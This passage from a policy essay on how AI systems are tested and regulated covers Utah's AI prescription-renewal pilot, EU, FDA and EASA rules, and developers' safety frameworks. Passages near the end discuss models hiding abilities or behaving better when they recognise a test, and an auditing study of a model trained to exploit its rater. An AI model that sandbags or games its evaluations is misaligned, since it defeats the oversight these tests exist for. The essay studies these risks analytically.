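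Under the delegation rule described earlier, a 1.2% error rate is acceptable if an error does less than about 82 times as much harm as a correct renewal does good. That may well be true for vitamin D. It is much less clear for blood thinners, because a wrong renewal can contribute to a fatal bleed, although a missed renewal can also lead to a dangerous clot.

It therefore matters whether the requirement of 250 reviews applies to all patients together or to each class of drug. The list has 192 drugs in nine classes, and only five of them are in the class that prevents clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of those five. Seven reviews without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 35%. Reviewing 250 patients in each class would have required 2,250 reviews and, if none found an error, lowered that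 limit to 1.2% for every class.

If physicians also find no serious error among the 1,000 patients in the second stage, the overall limit falls to 0.24%. Sampling in the third stage is better at detecting a large decline in performance than a rare error. For example, if the system issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten are seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

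### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

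Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that physicians were reviewing every renewal and states that the system must show consistent safety before the second stage. This addresses the worry about patients in the first stage well, but it doesn't settle how much evidence would be enough to remove the prior review.

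In its memorandum of May 6, the state makes the better argument that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. Covering clinicians approve requests from a queue, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. If that is the realistic alternative, the system doesn't have to match a careful physician with the full record. But the state concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine her, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

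The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records. The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats, and its office and the board have formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026), another critic, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

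Doctronic told Perrone in July that it expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in stage one, and no later account gives the stage. The pilot was among the state's continuing AI pilots in October, when *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described the programme's growth.

### Tests that would have added something

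The most useful addition to the evidence would have been a test with altered patient records. An evaluator takes a request that the system rightly approved and makes two versions of it. The first contains one change that should stop the renewal, such as a recent ulcer added to the record of a patient on a blood thinner. The second contains an irrelevant change, such as a different occupation. The system should escalate the first version and approve the second. Without the second version, a system that escalated every request would pass.

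Such a test supplies many cases that are rare in practice. If 2% of real requests involved a serious reason not to renew, the first 250 patients would include only about five such requests. If the evaluator instead writes 250 dangerous cases and the system catches them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its miss rate of 1.2% of dangerous cases, or about 0.024% of all requests. Showing the same with ordinary requests would take about 12,500 reviews without a dangerous renewal. The calculation assumes that the written cases are as hard to recognize as real ones, and that Doctronic hasn't trained its system on similar cases.

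Altering part of a record doesn't help if the system never sees that part. The memorandum lists facts missing from pharmacy records, including laboratory trends, a recent pregnancy and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for some antidepressants. Even a system with perfect medical knowledge could approve a harmful renewal if it lacked these facts, so the remedy is better records or better questions.

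Evaluators could test whether the system asks the right questions by having people act as patients and give misleading histories. An actor could say that nothing has changed, and mention a new painkiller or black stools only if the system asked specifically. The evaluators would know the true history from the actor's script, which Doctronic's physicians didn't have when they reviewed real conversations. People should play the patients because simulated patients in the earlier medical trial were a poor guide to real ones.

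Testing whether the system's stated reasons drive its decisions would probably add less. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point. If a log lists well-controlled blood pressure as the reason for a renewal, an evaluator could rerun the case with a higher reading and see whether the decision changes. This test would matter most in the third stage, when physicians see only a sample of cases and may rely on the logs to find patterns of error. In the first stage, a physician can check the facts of each case whether or not the system used them.

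### Why a narrow task needs less testing

The system mainly chooses between renewing a prescription and escalating it to a physician. A clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, and an unnecessary escalation usually does no more than take up a physician's time and delay the renewal. Ordinary software can enforce the drug list and compare doses. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs are low risk. Testing whether the system understands allergies would be unlikely to change a sensible decision to let it renew a patient's allergy tablets.

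Escalation reduces the need for understanding only if the system recognizes which cases to hand over. A fixed rule is enough when the database shows a new dose. The system needs more understanding when a patient on a blood thinner mentions feeling tired and dizzy, which could be a sign of internal bleeding. A state with a limited testing budget could therefore focus on higher-risk drugs and on dangerous cases that look routine.

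The evidence also applies only to the system and task that physicians reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, because physicians had judged 31% of escalations overly cautious. But they had judged the other 69% appropriate, and a more permissive system might approve some of those requests too. After such a change, the state should restart the count of 250.

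Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to much broader ones. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that its system is safe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah allowed a system from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. Nolla Health's system has to choose a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose, so Doctronic's record of renewals is little evidence that Nolla Health's system will choose well.

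## What do current rules and safety frameworks require?

The European Union's AI Act, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the leading developers' own safety frameworks concern how accurate a system is, how it handles errors, what harm it could help someone do, or whether a person can explain its decisions. They don't address whether the system understands its subject. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is fairly typical in also leaving out whether the system understands medicine. The AI Act requires understanding only from the people who oversee a system.

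### Accuracy and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that an amending law delaying them entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products that EU safety laws already cover.

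When the duties apply, a high-risk system will need "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and will have to perform consistently throughout its life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The European Commission must encourage benchmarks for measuring this, but the text doesn't say what level is appropriate. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

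It is unclear whether Article 15 covers the failures that tests with changed rules are meant to detect. It requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but a new income limit for benefits is none of these. The requirement for consistent performance might apply, since a system that keeps using the old limit becomes less accurate. If it doesn't, a provider could truthfully declare 94% accuracy on last year's applications and leave the benefits office to discover the errors under the new limit.

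For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. National authorities can later check the system, order corrections or withdraw it from the market. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher).

Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to design the system so that its overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not require a test of whether overseers can foresee the system's errors, though these requirements resemble one. A company could therefore comply on paper by training an overseer and giving her a stop button. The power to overrule a system may not be enough, since the recruiters who did worse with a more accurate assistant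 also had it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and the GDPR largely provides it for fully automated decisions.

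### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Yet the score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex.

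The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the Austrian court finds that the real profiling result differed from the one the company disclosed, the company must explain how the real result came about.

Under the ruling, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible, for this kind of profiling, to tell people how different data would have changed the result, but companies don't have to provide this information. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that doing so "could in particular be appropriate".

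This caution seems wise, because a true statement of this kind can leave out what matters most. Suppose an applicant scores 540 and needs 560. Two more years at her address would have added 25 points, so the lender can truthfully tell her she would have passed had she lived there longer. But her postcode may have lowered her score by 60 points, and she would not learn that from this explanation. She would learn much more if the lender varied each item of data in turn and reported every result.

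The lender also has to obtain these statements by rerunning the system with the changed data, which is easy for a scoring formula. Language models have often given wrong answers when asked what would have changed their decisions, so a lender that asks the model instead of rerunning it may get a false statement.

The ruling is less helpful to a customer who wants to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving the customer in the case the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU didn't adopt that list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. In such cases the regulator or court is much better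 placed than the customer to test whether the explanation is faithful.

### Evidence that rises with the stakes

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer to the delegation rule described earlier. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It calls for "credibility", defined as evidence-based trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. A drug company first states the question the model will help answer, the model's exact role, and what other evidence will bear on the question. The company then rates the risk on two scales. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely the harm is.

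In the guidance's first example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone decides, and a mistake could kill someone far from help, so the model's influence and the consequences of a mistake are both rated high, which makes the overall risk high. In the second example, a model checks photographs of Drug B vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A wrong volume is also serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

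A little algebra shows why influence matters. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that an independent check catches, and L the harm from an error that nobody catches. The expected harm per case is

$$e\,(1-c)\,L$$

If a check catches 90% of a model's errors, the model can make ten times as many errors as it could without the check and cause the same expected harm. The FDA gives no such formula and leaves the ratings to expert judgement.

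The value of c also depends on the kind of error. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. If 30% of the vials are underfilled, the sample will almost certainly include at least one, but if only one vial is, the chance of picking it is 0.2%. The medium rating for Drug B is therefore reasonable if the main worry is a fault that affects much of a batch, but rather generous for isolated errors.

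For high-risk models, the guidance recommends stricter performance criteria and more detail about the model and its training data. Because people may find it hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, it also recommends that companies describe how they built and tested the model. If the evidence falls short, a company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, which makes a poorly understood model acceptable because less depends on it. The company can also test the model more rigorously, or change or abandon the proposed use.

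The guidance isn't binding. It came out in January 2025, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft.

### A licensing exam for medical AI

In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA considers a "competency-based" approach that is much closer to a test of understanding and is modelled on how doctors train and qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its two parts. Benchmarks would first test whether the device has the clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safe behaviour and generalizability its use requires. Clinical confirmation would follow, for instance with real patient records, people acting as patients, or a trial run in which the device's output doesn't affect care.

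The second part is essential because exam scores poorly predicted how models performed with real users in the earlier medical trial. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it. That is the right system to evaluate, since it is the one patients will use.

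Lenz is unsure whether the language of competency adds anything, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. The objection has some force, since the choice and number of test cases matter more to patients than the terminology, and the paper leaves sample sizes open. The paper sorts devices by how much they do on their own and how serious a wrong output would be, but Covington points out that it doesn't say how much evidence each combination requires. The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is roughly the bargain Utah made.

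The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, so its contents are not yet policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

### Generalization and explanation in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks for evidence of generalization in its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera system that recognizes runways, these might include the types of runway, the weather and the angle of approach. The applicant then has to give quantifiable bounds on how well performance generalizes within those conditions, and the system has to monitor whether its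 inputs stay within them.

A simple bound of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a finished model takes a test of n independent cases drawn from the intended conditions, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the last term, which allows for sampling error, is about 1.2 percentage points. Making it a hundred times smaller would take 100 million images. If the model makes no errors in 10,000 images, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit of 0.03% on its error rate. That is still far from aviation's usual standard for catastrophic failures, which is about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate, so designers have to limit what the system can do or add independent protection.

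The bound applies only within the defined range of conditions, so the system has to monitor its inputs. This is a sensible way to handle the scope of a claim, but it suits a runway detector better than a chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

EASA also asks for explanations that let the user judge whether an output is appropriate. A pilot with seconds to react can make better use of a highlighted runway edge, which she can compare with the view outside, than of a long account of the network's reasoning. EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

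### Therapy rules that don't depend on a test

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

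Illinois bans AI therapists regardless of their test results. This keeps out bad systems that would pass a test, but also any system that could help a patient with panic attacks as well as a person could. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, instead requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Neither state's rules depend on whether a system is conscious.

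### Evaluation standards in the EU code of practice

For the most capable general-purpose models, EU rules focus mainly on what could happen if people misused a model or lost control of it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

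The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound for the test as the evaluators ran it, and external validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. External validity is the closest the code comes to requiring evaluators to examine what produced a score, since a result that depends on a particular phrasing won't hold elsewhere. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote all three properties.

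The code's strictest requirements concern hidden abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do and minimise the risk that it deceives its testers. Their effort must match what a likely misuser could manage. For example, if a criminal group could give the model extra tools and train it further, evaluators should do so too. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, includes safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in a framework based partly on the code.

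Independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access evaluators should have, including to the model's activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with this access could intervene on the model's representations, but outside evaluators often get much less. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable by its own criteria must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

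### Developers' thresholds for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

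Anthropic also sets a lower threshold for known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

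Under these frameworks, a model that does well on a test faces more restrictions, so the most costly mistake is to miss an ability that is there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can help design a novel weapon. The tests detect this ability in 90% of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

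If the model holds back during testing, or the evaluators fail to draw out what it can do, the tests might detect only 40% of dangerous models. The same negative result would then leave a 13% chance that the model is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards does 20 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, the safeguards are worth using whenever that chance is above 5%. A developer that trusted the 90% figure would wrongly leave them out.

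This worry is reasonable because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test, and Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. A developer can act before it has proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But safeguards may also block biologists working on vaccines.

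Whether the model understands biology matters little for the lower threshold, since a memorized procedure may be enough to help a novice. It matters more for the higher threshold, because nobody has written down a procedure for making a novel weapon.

The frameworks leave the main judgement to the company that wants to release the model. The table compares them with the other rules.

| Rule or framework | Property tested | Evidence accepted | Who judges | After an unfavourable result |
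|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Accuracy, robustness and scope for human oversight | Provider's tests and documentation | Usually the provider; authorities can check | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| GDPR, as interpreted by the CJEU | Whether a person can understand and contest a decision | Intelligible account of the procedure actually applied | Data protection authorities and courts | Order to explain; possible fine |
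| FDA draft guidance on drugs | Credibility for one context of use | Evidence in proportion to influence and consequence | FDA | More evidence, or a changed or rejected use |
| EASA guidance | Generalization within defined conditions; usable explanations | Performance bounds, tests and monitoring | EASA | No approval |
| Illinois therapy law | Whether a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Professional's licence and role | State regulator | Fine |
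| EU code of practice | Severe risks from general-purpose models | Valid tests that draw out hidden abilities | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; Commission supervises | More safeguards, restriction or no release |
| Developers' frameworks | Dangerous abilities | Capability tests and expert judgement | Developer | More safeguards or a delay if the ability is found |

### Proposals to require that developers understand their models

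Some researchers want regulators to ask for more than tests of a model's behavior. In *Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations* (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers should have to demonstrate, by any method they choose, that they understand their models. He thinks tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but are much worse at showing that a capable model won't do it, because a deceptive model would behave well while its developers watched.

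This is a demand on people, so even the developer of the look-up table for falling objects would pass easily.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He thought the field was too immature for governments to make this a condition of release, and instead suggested requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

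The main objection is that no agreed measure exists of how well anyone understands a model. A rule might require developers to explain some percentage of a model's behaviour, but the developers would have to decide what counts as an explanation. With a flexible enough mapping, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, and a developer under pressure to release would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient method. The leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models.

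Hubinger recognized the difficulty and discussed several possible measures. One was causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another was how well developers can predict a model's behavior in new situations. He worried that success at predicting ordinary behavior might not carry over to predicting the rare, deliberate failures that matter most.

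His third suggestion, the auditing game, seems the most practical. One team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it. The game tests whether the developer's methods find problems, so nobody has to agree on what counts as a complete explanation. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rated its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

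A regulator could turn the search for planted flaws into a release test with a measurable error rate, but the results would support only modest claims. If 20 flaws were planted and a developer found them all, its methods could still miss up to about 14% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. Flaws that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the model conceals them.

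Supporters of a stricter rule also reply that the lack of a measure is itself a reason for caution. If nobody can show that they understand a model capable of causing a catastrophe, perhaps nobody should release it. This position is coherent, but at present it would probably stop the release of every frontier model. Its supporters therefore need to argue that the benefits of a halt would outweigh the harms, and can't present the rule as an ordinary testing requirement that a diligent developer could meet.
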